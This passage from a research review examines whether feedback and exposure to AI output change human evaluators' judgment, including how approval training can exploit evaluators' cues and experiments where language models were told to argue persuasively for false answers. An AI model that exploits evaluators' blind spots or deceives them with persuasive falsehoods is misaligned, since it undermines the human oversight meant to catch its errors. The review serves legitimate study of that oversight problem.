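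Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact. They distinguish the setting where a person learns from the setting where she uses what she learned, and ask how closely the information in the two settings matches. In a kind environment, they match exactly or differ only by chance. Their example is a manager who hires people on the basis of a test. Her environment could be wicked in several ways:

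- **Missing cases:** she never sees how the low scorers would have performed, because she didn't hire them.
- **A changed pool:** the strongest candidates stop applying, and she doesn't know it.
- **Special treatment:** the people she hires get excellent mentors, so they do better than they otherwise would have.
- **An irrelevant cue:** she judges by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance.

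With enough random noise, a person may predict less accurately in a kind environment than in some wicked ones. But random errors tend to even out with more experience, while systematic errors may not shrink at all.

The changed pool has a close parallel in AI. Suppose an evaluator learned her job on early models, whose right answers were often polished and whose wrong answers were often clumsy. Polish was then a useful cue, and accurate feedback taught her to use it. Approval training later makes right and wrong answers alike polished. If she still relies on polish, she will accept more wrong answers, even though her standard hasn't changed. This is exploitation of a fixed weakness, one that accurate feedback created.

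Hogarth and colleagues note that even a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they learn the seasons. But it is hard to see how an evaluator could learn in advance which of her cues the next model will make unreliable.

Misleading experience can also make people too harsh. In the hot stove effect, someone gets a bad result, avoids whatever led to it, and so never finds out whether that result was typical. A programmer who gives up on an AI assistant after one bad answer may still distrust it long after it has improved.

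### The cases a judge never sees

Missing cases matter so much because people constantly act on their own judgments. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgment that research shows to be poor. They built a formal model of someone who makes a judgment, acts on it and later sees an outcome. Summarizing that work in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), they stressed that the person usually sees outcomes only for the cases she accepted. Whether those outcomes look good depends on her skill, but also on what share of all cases would have succeeded, what share she accepts, and how much being accepted helps them succeed. In their model, overconfidence in poor judgment could develop and persist under a wide range of conditions.

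Suppose 60 of 100 proposals would succeed if funded. A judge with no skill funds 50 at random, and on average 30 of them succeed. She sees more successes than failures and concludes that she judges proposals well. She never learns that 30 of the 50 she rejected would have succeeded too.

The table compares her with a judge who has some skill, then changes her circumstances in two ways. In one, accepted proposals get extra help that turns half the failures into successes. In the other, the proposals are better, and 80 of the 100 would succeed. A proposal counts as wrong for the false positive rate if it would fail without help.

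| | Succeed among the 50 accepted | Would have succeeded among the 50 rejected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Some skill | 40 | 20 | 25% |
| No skill, with extra help | 40 | 30 | 50% |
| No skill, better proposals | 40 | 40 | 50% |

The judge sees only the first column of results, where three of the four rows are identical. An unskilled judge who gets extra help or better proposals has the same record as a skilled one.

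The last row shows how approval-driven drift could go unnoticed. If a skilled judge slowly loses her skill while the proposals improve, her success rate can stay at 80% even as her false positive rate doubles from 25% to 50%. The proposals she accepts keep working out, so she has little reason to suspect that her judgment has got worse. This could happen with AI output, because training on approval can make a model more accurate as well as more persuasive.

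People can find out whether their rejections are sound by testing some of what they reject. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives his best service to the customers he expects to tip well. Those customers do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To learn whether he can really predict tips, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, and he would lose money if his predictions were good.

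A small test may not be enough, either. If the unskilled judge in the original example funded 10 of her 50 rejected proposals at random, she should expect 6 to succeed, while the skilled judge running the same test should expect 4. But the unskilled judge would get 4 or fewer about one time in seven, and might wrongly conclude that she had rejected the right proposals.

This problem is much easier to solve for some AI outputs. A developer can run a rejected program as easily as an accepted one, and can check rejected and accepted answers to a math problem against the same key. A rejected business strategy is harder to test because nobody can easily adopt it as well as the accepted one.

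### The records of professions

Weather forecasters are the best-known success. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977, according to Larrick and Feiler, that when forecasters predicted a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In general research on confidence, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Forecasters make predictions every day, find out within about 24 hours whether it rained, and use the same definition of rain each time. Studies have also found nearly perfect calibration among experienced bridge players and people who bet on horse races.

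Someone can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two evaluators rate 200 AI answers, of which 140 are right. One says "70% likely to be right" about every answer. The other says 90% about 150 answers, of which 135 are right, and 10% about the remaining 50, of which 5 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second can pick out most of the errors.

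A scoring rule such as the Brier score can show the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The evaluator who always says 70% scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.09, although a developer who checked only calibration would consider them equally good.

Political experts did much worse than weather forecasters. In research that Philip Tetlock published in 2005, highly educated and experienced experts tried to forecast political and economic events years ahead. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better on political events than untrained people who read newspapers, while Larrick and Feiler report that they did only marginally better than novices.

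Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical events are too complex to predict. The comparison between experts and novices isn't enough to support that conclusion, because the experts also lacked good feedback. Outcomes came years later, and each situation was close to unique. The experts may only have lacked the chance to learn how to predict such events, but more feedback won't help if the events can't be predicted. Long-range advice from AI systems raises the same uncertainty, and a poor record among human judges wouldn't show whether the outcomes were unpredictable or the judges had lacked feedback.

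Psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 review of research on many occupations listed physicians, nurses and auditors both among those who showed real expertise and among those who did poorly, depending on the task. An emergency doctor quickly sees whether a patient stabilizes but may never learn how the patient did in the long run. The patients who come back are an unrepresentative group, and their outcomes also reflect later treatment and their own behavior.

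One medical experiment suggests that a real skill can be narrow. Doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from an accurate written list of the visible features, or from the list followed by the photograph. The list made trainee doctors more accurate, but it made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. An AI system that summarizes a case before the doctor examines it might help a beginner and hinder an expert.

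These records fit the two conditions well, but they are weaker evidence about feedback than they may seem, because people weren't randomly assigned to become forecasters or political commentators, and the two jobs differ in much more than how soon outcomes arrive. The published literature may also understate how good people's judgment is. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) searched more than 3,500 abstracts for studies of judgment and found that researchers cited evidence of poor performance more often than evidence of good performance.

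Laboratory studies can control the feedback, but their results also vary, showing that feedback can help but people don't reliably learn from it. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, found that base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when interpreting evidence about it, persisted even as people accumulated informative feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe more encouraging experiments, in which people who watched the simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another gave quite accurate answers to problems that people typically get wrong. EADM's page *Lifetime achievement award to Robin M. Hogarth* notes that participants in many classic studies of judgment received no feedback.

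### Whether calibration carries over

A manager who asks one AI assistant for both formulas and advice needs to know whether catching errors in the formulas will help her judge the advice. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to state more accurate probabilities, and people improved on the tasks they practiced. But Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that the improvement didn't carry over to tasks that asked for the same kind of answer about different content. It should have carried over if people had only needed to learn how to turn a feeling of certainty into a number.

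Koriat and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident partly because they give more weight to evidence for their chosen answer than to evidence against it. If so, it should help to write down as much relevant evidence as possible before choosing an answer or rating confidence in it. This habit is general, so it could also limit errors in a field with no outcomes to check judgments against, if people kept using it there.

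Research on expertise gives little reason to expect much transfer of judgment between fields. Larrick and Feiler call the lack of transfer one of the main findings in that literature. A chess player's skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to an ability to detect fraud. An expert money manager may know when to cut her losses on an investment but not in a relationship. Larrick and Feiler add that little research has examined whether anyone makes good decisions across many fields. One study they cite suggests that the experience people gain with age improves their calibration, even though aging makes some other decisions worse. People may therefore learn something from general life experience that they don't learn from a short training course.

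Skill at one task does not always carry over to another, even within the same job. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and auditors may be better at judging unpaid customer bills than at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule.

People who are good at one kind of judgment may become overconfident about another. Kahneman's examples are financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and very little on their long-term ones. Being right about the short term can make them feel qualified to judge the long term. After catching several bad formulas from her assistant, the manager may likewise feel sure that she would notice bad advice. Good feedback on formulas would then make her worse at judging advice, because she would check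 it less.

Klein's experts seem to avoid this. Weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their own area and know who could answer better. Kahneman and Klein connect this with clear feedback, standard methods and direct consequences for mistakes. This observation comes from researchers who know these professions, not from an experiment, but it counts against Wentworth's suggestion that people seldom generalize from what they know about the limits of judgment in their own field.

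### Learning a skill and keeping it

None of these studies shows that feedback would protect an already skilled judge from steady exposure to work that is persuasive but wrong. Weather forecasters don't face this problem, because the weather isn't optimized for their approval. Their errors may be small because feedback is strong or because little pushes them in the wrong direction, and we can't tell which from their record alone.

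Bridge and poker are closer to the case of AI optimized for approval, because opponents have reason to mislead each other. Players still become skilled, and experienced bridge players become well calibrated, so deception alone doesn't prevent learning. But a hand of cards takes minutes, and players soon see how much they lost. A person who reads AI policy advice may face equally convincing errors for years without discovering any of them.

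The stock market is a better comparison for how approval training affects cues. A sign that a share is cheap stops being useful once enough traders act on it. Larrick and Feiler point out that experts can estimate what a company is worth, even though they find it extremely hard to predict changes in its share price. Similarly, approval training might make an evaluator's task harder without changing her standard. She could still recognize a terrible answer but be unable to choose between the answers that remain after training, because training has already made the cues she relies on uninformative.

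In this literature, the most plausible way for an evaluator's standard to change is through learning she doesn't notice. Hogarth describes evidence that people record how often they encounter things without trying to, and can later use that information for tasks they never expected. An evaluator who reads thousands of AI answers will probably absorb what a typical answer looks like, whether or not she wants to. For her standard to change, she would also have to treat what is typical as what is good, and the research on frequency doesn't show that people do this.

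Averaging evaluators' ratings wouldn't remove a bias they all shared. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients, whose correct category was independently known, was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because they applied the same weights every time, unlike the clinicians. A reward model also learns to imitate human judges and could improve on them in the same way, but it would reproduce any error they made consistently, such as a shared preference for a confident tone.

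Goldberg's method could also help detect drift. Researchers could fit a model to an evaluator's ratings before and after months of exposure to AI output, and compare the weight she gives to tone, length and evidence. She would need to rate the same saved outputs both times.

Researchers would also have to make sure that the AI system wasn't influencing a person at the moment of judgment. In three experiments reported in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), some people wrote down their own estimate before seeing an adviser's, while others saw the adviser's first. People in the second group could take their agreement with the adviser as support for his estimate, even if they agreed only because they had already seen it. This effect comes from a single exposure and might be gone the next day. Similarly, Kahneman and Klein cite evidence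 that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, but people might recover once they had to work alone again. Research on lesions that doctors miss in colonoscopies after working with AI addresses lasting change more directly, and games in which an AI adviser's scores arrive late let researchers vary the feedback itself.

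## Repeated measurements of evaluators exposed to AI output

A few studies have repeatedly measured the judgment of scientists, doctors and online volunteers who worked with AI. Some found that people's own judgments changed, but none has shown that optimizing AI for approval causes judgment to drift.

### Separating better ideas from a softer standard

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a test. In each of two waves, 63 researchers at Duke University each rated the same unchanged research idea along with six AI-generated ones. The unchanged idea came from a paper that other people in the researcher's field had published. All seven ideas had the same format and appeared in shuffled order.

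Zhang and colleagues selected the AI ideas partly for approval. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 candidates for each researcher, and an automated evaluator picked six for the first wave using criteria fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues then adjusted the evaluator to match the human ratings from that wave and used it to pick six for the second. If the second selection scored higher, either the ideas were better or the raters had become easier to please. The repeated idea can separate these explanations because its quality hadn't changed.

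The AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher, less than the repeated idea's rise of 0.44. For each researcher, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change on the repeated idea from the change on the AI ideas. The average difference was −0.16. Excluding the AI ideas that had appeared in both waves reduced a gain of 0.57 points to 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning disappear once they account for the changed standard, but their data are too noisy to settle this. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the repeated idea runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the average standard may not have moved. The rise became statistically significant under some methods of removing outliers but not others. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the uncorrected gain of 0.29.

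The scores were noisy partly because individual researchers were inconsistent. Test-retest reliability was about 0.59, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave her idea the same score both times. With this much variation, a study would need about 200 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.44 points.

Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that AI caused it, because every group in the study saw AI ideas. The researchers might have grown used to the rating form or read something new in the weeks between ratings. The human-written ideas also scored much higher than the AI ones, so the human idea may have looked better after the researchers had read several weaker ones. In that case, AI exposure would have had a different effect from the suspected one, making the raters more generous toward the work least typical of AI.

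A human-written idea can also fail to reveal drift, because an evaluator who becomes lenient only toward features typical of AI output may rate it as before. Zhang and colleagues partly checked for this with a separate group of 24 researchers, who rated the same seven ideas, including the AI ones, in both waves. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.13 points, which chance could easily explain.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the researchers had changed what they valued. The researchers had scored eight qualities separately, such as originality and clarity, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate how much each one contributed to the overall rating. These weights didn't change significantly between waves. If the researchers' standard changed, they probably became more lenient overall. But nobody knows which ideas would have worked, so more lenient ratings could have been more accurate.

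### Learning an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes a series of experiments, most of which had known correct answers. In one task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but a group of 50 people called 53% of all the sets sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets sad.

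The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. If 53% of the training answers are "sad" and a classifier can't tell the sets apart, it will be right most often by guessing "sad" every time. The classifier did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with the same imbalance.

Another 50 people then judged 150 sets of faces alone and 300 with the classifier. On each of the 300, they gave their own answer first, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change theirs. Working alone, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. With the classifier, the share they called sad in their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave those answers before seeing the classifier's, so they must have learned its bias and applied it to new faces rather than copied it.

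People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change, partly because those answers were less biased. Beliefs about the source also affected people's judgments. When Glickman and Sharot presented the human answers as coming from an AI, the share of sets that people called sad rose from 49.0% to 54.6% over the session.

In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised the average bias in their estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a longer follow-up with 50 new people, the average bias was 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The accurate and biased algorithms had about equally large effects, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

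After each estimate, people saw the algorithm's figure but not the true one. If they took it for the truth, they were learning from it as they would from an outcome. In that case, the accurate algorithm gave them good feedback, while the biased algorithm's feedback contained its own errors. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be rational to learn from a source that seems better than oneself. An evaluator who checks her judgment against an AI's answer could become less accurate in the same way, while believing she was correcting herself.

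The AI was present until the end of these two tasks, so they can't show whether the bias lasts without it. In a third experiment, participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and made similar choices afterward. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect therefore continued after the AI pictures were gone, but the second test came right after the viewing, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether it would have lasted longer.

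In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught errors more reliably than those who favored automation. This finding compares different people and doesn't show that anyone's standard changed.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong, to see whether first impressions affected how people treated the rest. They do not single out early errors as an important influence. Even a strong effect would have been weak evidence of drift, since someone who sees three mistakes in a row has good reason to trust the source less.

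One of their main findings was that requiring some workers to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them accept more wrong suggestions. This matters for measuring drift because evaluators may accept more errors if a second test is more tiring than the first, even though their standard hasn't changed.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The longest exposures come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected adenomas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others,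 so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

The study covered 19 endoscopists with an average of almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

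A doctor would have trouble noticing such a decline in her own work because her feedback is selective. Pathologists examine the tissue she removes, so she soon learns whether a growth was an adenoma, but she doesn't find out right away about the adenomas she missed. In 40 examinations, the decline would mean finding adenomas in about 9 patients instead of 11, a difference she could easily put down to luck.

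The AI may not have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The patients may also have differed between the periods. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference. The largest fall, 12.1 points, was at the center that started with the highest detection rate. An unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average even if nobody's skill changes.

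The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, a lower rate than they had reached without AI a few months earlier. This is also puzzling, because similar systems raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in randomized trials. The data fit two explanations. Something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in all the later examinations, or, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the doctors' skill had declined and the AI made up part of the loss. They add that the randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered.

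Critics also questioned whether a decline would be harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at about 0.06 per unassisted examination. But these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a sizable change. Replying to the letter, the Polish team called its work hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

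### Whether the loss lasts

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before and during a period of AI use, and after the AI was completely removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

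| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group found growths at a significantly different rate after AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth fell by an estimated 7% (95% interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise). The adjusted estimate in the Polish study was a 31% fall. The Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

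Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unassisted examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may become less watchful while they regularly use AI, then recover after they stop. A temporary lapse like this would matter to patients, but it wouldn't be drift in the sense used here.

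The Norwegian trial may also have missed a real effect. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the first and last phases were almost a year and a half apart on average, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The doctors also estimated the size of each growth themselves, without confirmation from a pathologist. If they began to see borderline growths as larger, their detection rate would rise even if they found no more growths.

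Two other studies also did not find a decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Over that time, doctors' skills could have improved for other reasons, masking a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists who had trained with or without AI and reported that those who trained with it later performed better. With six doctors, the result could easily reflect differences between the individuals, but nothing in the study suggests harm.

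Recorded examinations with known adenomas would make a better test. Doctors could judge the same videos before a period of AI use and some weeks after it ended, so differences between patients couldn't affect the result.

### Which systems were optimized for approval

Most of the AI systems in these studies were not optimized for approval, so the results say little directly about systems that are.

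| Study | AI system | Optimized for approval? | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, plus an evaluator that selected its ideas | Yes: OpenAI used human preferences in training GPT-4o, and earlier ratings guided the second selection | Six ideas in each wave |
| Glickman and Sharot | A classifier, simple programmed algorithms and an image generator | No: the classifier imitated people's answers, and nobody selected the outputs for approval | Up to 300 answers, or a series of pictures |
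| Beck and colleagues | Suggestions that the researchers controlled and presented as AI output | No | Ten suggestions |
| Budzyń and colleagues | A system that marks growths | No: its purpose is detection | About three months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Another system that marks growths | No: its purpose is detection | About 100 examinations or more for most doctors |

In the only study that used approval-optimized output, each researcher saw a dozen AI ideas in total, while a professional evaluator may read that many answers in a morning. The studies with long exposure used AI that helps doctors find growths, rather than AI that produces work for them to judge. A doctor may search less carefully because the AI usually finds the growths, without starting to mistake bad work for good.

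Approval-optimized systems could change people's standards more than the systems in these studies did, because their errors are harder to notice and people have less reason to resist them. They could also change standards less, because they are trained on what people already like. A system that only matched people's existing standards would give them little reason to change.

Glickman and Sharot's classifier shows how such a system could still increase people's bias. It learned from slightly biased human answers, exaggerated the bias, and passed the larger bias on to the next group. A reward model also learns from noisy human judgments. Suppose it learns that people prefer the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 53% of the time. Even if the reward model doesn't exaggerate this preference, a system trained to maximize its score would have a reason to choose the more confident answer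 every time. Evaluators would then see confident answers far more often than they had preferred them, and might come to expect them.

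## Experiments that show people the correct answer or withhold it

Unlike the studies of scientists, doctors and volunteers, which tracked people's judgment over time, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who saw the correct answers with people who didn't. Those who saw the answers learned within a few rounds how far to trust an AI adviser, while those who didn't kept trusting an adviser that was always wrong. It is much less clear that seeing the answers made anyone better at judging the advice itself.

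### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions each about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and saying how confident they were. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say when it was half as big as on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and the tempting wrong answer is day 5. People in the first two experiments got only about half of the questions right.

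She then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that Jones and colleagues had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, making false claims if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how often participants switched to its answer.

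The first experiment had 123 students, who all saw the correct answers, and the second had 128, who didn't. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser was right half the time. To make persuasion harder in the third experiment, Jones and colleagues chose as the fifth question the one that each participant had been most confident about and had answered correctly, so the adviser was always wrong. The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer.

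| Fifth question | Adviser's record so far | Saw the correct answers | Didn't see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One she was unsure about (experiments 1 and 2) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One she was sure about and had right (experiment 3) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row. In the third experiment, the adviser that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive, though chance could explain the difference. With feedback, an adviser's record strongly affected how persuasive it was.

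The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants could have differed in ways that affected the comparison. In the third, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not. About half of those students had conversations, and the rest received short hints.

### What feedback did to trust

The third experiment also shows a limit of judging a source by its record. Because the adviser's last claim was always false, everyone who switched accepted a wrong answer. Averaged over the two advisers, about 44% of people switched with feedback and 43% without. Feedback made people more suspicious of the adviser that had misled them, but apparently less suspicious of the one that hadn't, and the two effects canceled out.

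This balance comes from the design of the experiment. In ordinary life, an adviser that has been right four times is more likely to be right the fifth time, so it is sensible to trust it more. But an AI system may be much better at some tasks than others. If people can check it only on the tasks it does well, accurate feedback could make them easier to mislead on the rest.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and lose it when they see evidence of errors, rather than starting skeptical and building trust. In their fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation, before they knew anything about its record, switched to its answer 83% of the time. The data are less clear on whether a good record can raise trust further. In one comparison from the same experiment, a good record raised the switching rate from 74% to 90%, but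 when measured from a different starting point, the rise could have been due to chance.

Feedback didn't lower trust as much as the evidence warranted, either. On questions with two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since anyone who notices the pattern can pick the other answer. In the first experiment, people had seen such an adviser fail four times, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because people were so unsure of these questions. The same people rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, so they expressed more distrust in the questionnaire than in their choices.

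People were also poor at working out why the adviser was wrong. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. A person who blames honest mistakes may keep trusting the system wherever it seems knowledgeable.

### Judging the advice itself

People who have learned to distrust one adviser may be no better at recognizing a bad argument from another. If feedback had improved their judgment of arguments, false claims should have persuaded them less often than true ones by the first experiment's final conversation. In that conversation, the adviser persuaded people 82% of the time with false claims and 76% with true ones, a difference that chance could explain.

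This was a harsh test, though, because people knew little about the topics of the final questions, and the answers to four unrelated puzzles were unlikely to help with a fifth. For example, learning the answer to the sourdough question teaches someone something about doubling, but it won't help her decide whether a billiard ball is rougher than an exact model of the Earth of the same size.

Across all four experiments, true claims had an advantage. In first and final conversations, where the adviser's record couldn't account for the difference, Jones and colleagues found that language models persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. The gap grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in her answer to about 17 points for someone 90% confident. Most of the gap came from people who were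 confident and right, and so were harder to talk out of their answers.

An evaluator can't rely on this protection, because she doesn't know when her confidence is justified. When participants were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. They were also this confident in only a fifth of their answers, and people probably consult AI most often about things they are unsure of.

Some of the advantage may have come from the models rather than from people's judgment. GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up while defending a false answer, including in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations where a model gave up, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although true claims still did better among confident people. GPT-5, which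 replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, never gave up in its 702 conversations. Part of that change came from dropping the questions that had caused the most trouble, but a model that follows its instructions more firmly may also give people fewer chances to notice that it is wrong.

Without feedback, people who resisted false claims didn't become more suspicious of the adviser that made them. In the early conversations of the third experiment, people who never saw the correct answers accepted 81% of the true claims they had disagreed with and 48% of the false ones. So those whose adviser was always wrong had rejected many of its claims, yet in the fifth conversation it persuaded them as often as the reliable adviser persuaded others. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If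 so, seeing outcomes helps partly by confirming suspicions people already have.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did know more about it, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Both results are correlations, and the experiments didn't test whether encouraging people to think harder would help.

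To test whether feedback improves an evaluator's standard, researchers would show people the correct answers for many outputs of one kind, then have them judge new ones without naming the source. Jones and colleagues' participants always knew they were talking to the same adviser, whereas raters in RLHF often don't know the source of the outputs they judge.

The experiments also can't show what happens over months of use. Each participant had five conversations in one session, and the conversations in the first experiment averaged a little over a minute. Jones and colleagues measured people's answers immediately afterward and didn't pay them for accuracy. People with more at stake might have checked the arguments more carefully.

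### Bare hints and human advisers

Half of the students in the third experiment received a single line giving the AI's answer, with no explanation. These hints changed fewer final answers than conversations did (17% compared with 42%), but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

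The simplest explanation is that people learned how well the AI's answer predicted the correct one, which doesn't require a relationship with the adviser. The experiment can't fully rule out an additional effect of conversation, since records seemed to matter somewhat more in conversation on one of the two measures.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Some of the 386 American adults who took part acted as advisers, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Jones and colleagues didn't tell them whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed it was an AI. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

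In the final conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People had noticed which human advisers were more accurate, but didn't rely on them much more.

One possible reason is that the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One human adviser told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. If poor explanations kept these advisers from getting credit for being right, fluent explanations may help AI systems earn more trust with the same record of accuracy.

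The human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing against it, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. The AI's 15-point gap could have been due to chance, and the experiment did not show that it differed from the humans' 32-point gap. Still, the results raise the possibility that people detect falsehoods less well when talking with AI than with each other.

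### When people see the answer and don't change their minds

Prompt and accurate feedback can still leave many people's opinions unchanged. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people chose whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was correct, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future.

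Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with what Bayes' rule would imply. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right with probability p, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen S answers. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, her new estimate should be:

(S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

If she starts at 80% with S = 10, then sees 3 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, she should end at 11/20, or 55%. People's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would leave her at roughly 67%. For most people, Biswas and colleagues worked out S from what they said they would believe after seeing one correct or one wrong answer, so the study mostly compared people with their own stated willingness to change their minds.

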